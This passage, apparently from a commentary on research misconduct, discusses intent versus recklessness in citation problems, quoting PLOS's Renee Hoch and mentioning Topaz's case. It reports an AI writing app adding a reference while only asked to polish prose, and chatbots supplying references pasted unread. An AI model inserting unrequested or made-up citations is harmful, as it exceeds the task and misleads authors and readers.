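Renee Hoch, head of publication ethics at PLOS, told Retraction Watch that misconduct includes an element of intent and that institutions, not journals, must decide whether it has occurred. She is right that journals can't settle it, but US rules also cover recklessness, so lack of intent isn't a complete defence. It is harder to tell which authors knew the risk and ignored it. Someone who asks a chatbot for 20 references and pastes them in unread has little excuse. Indifference would be much harder to prove in Topaz's case, because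 he was only using the app to polish his prose when it added a reference.
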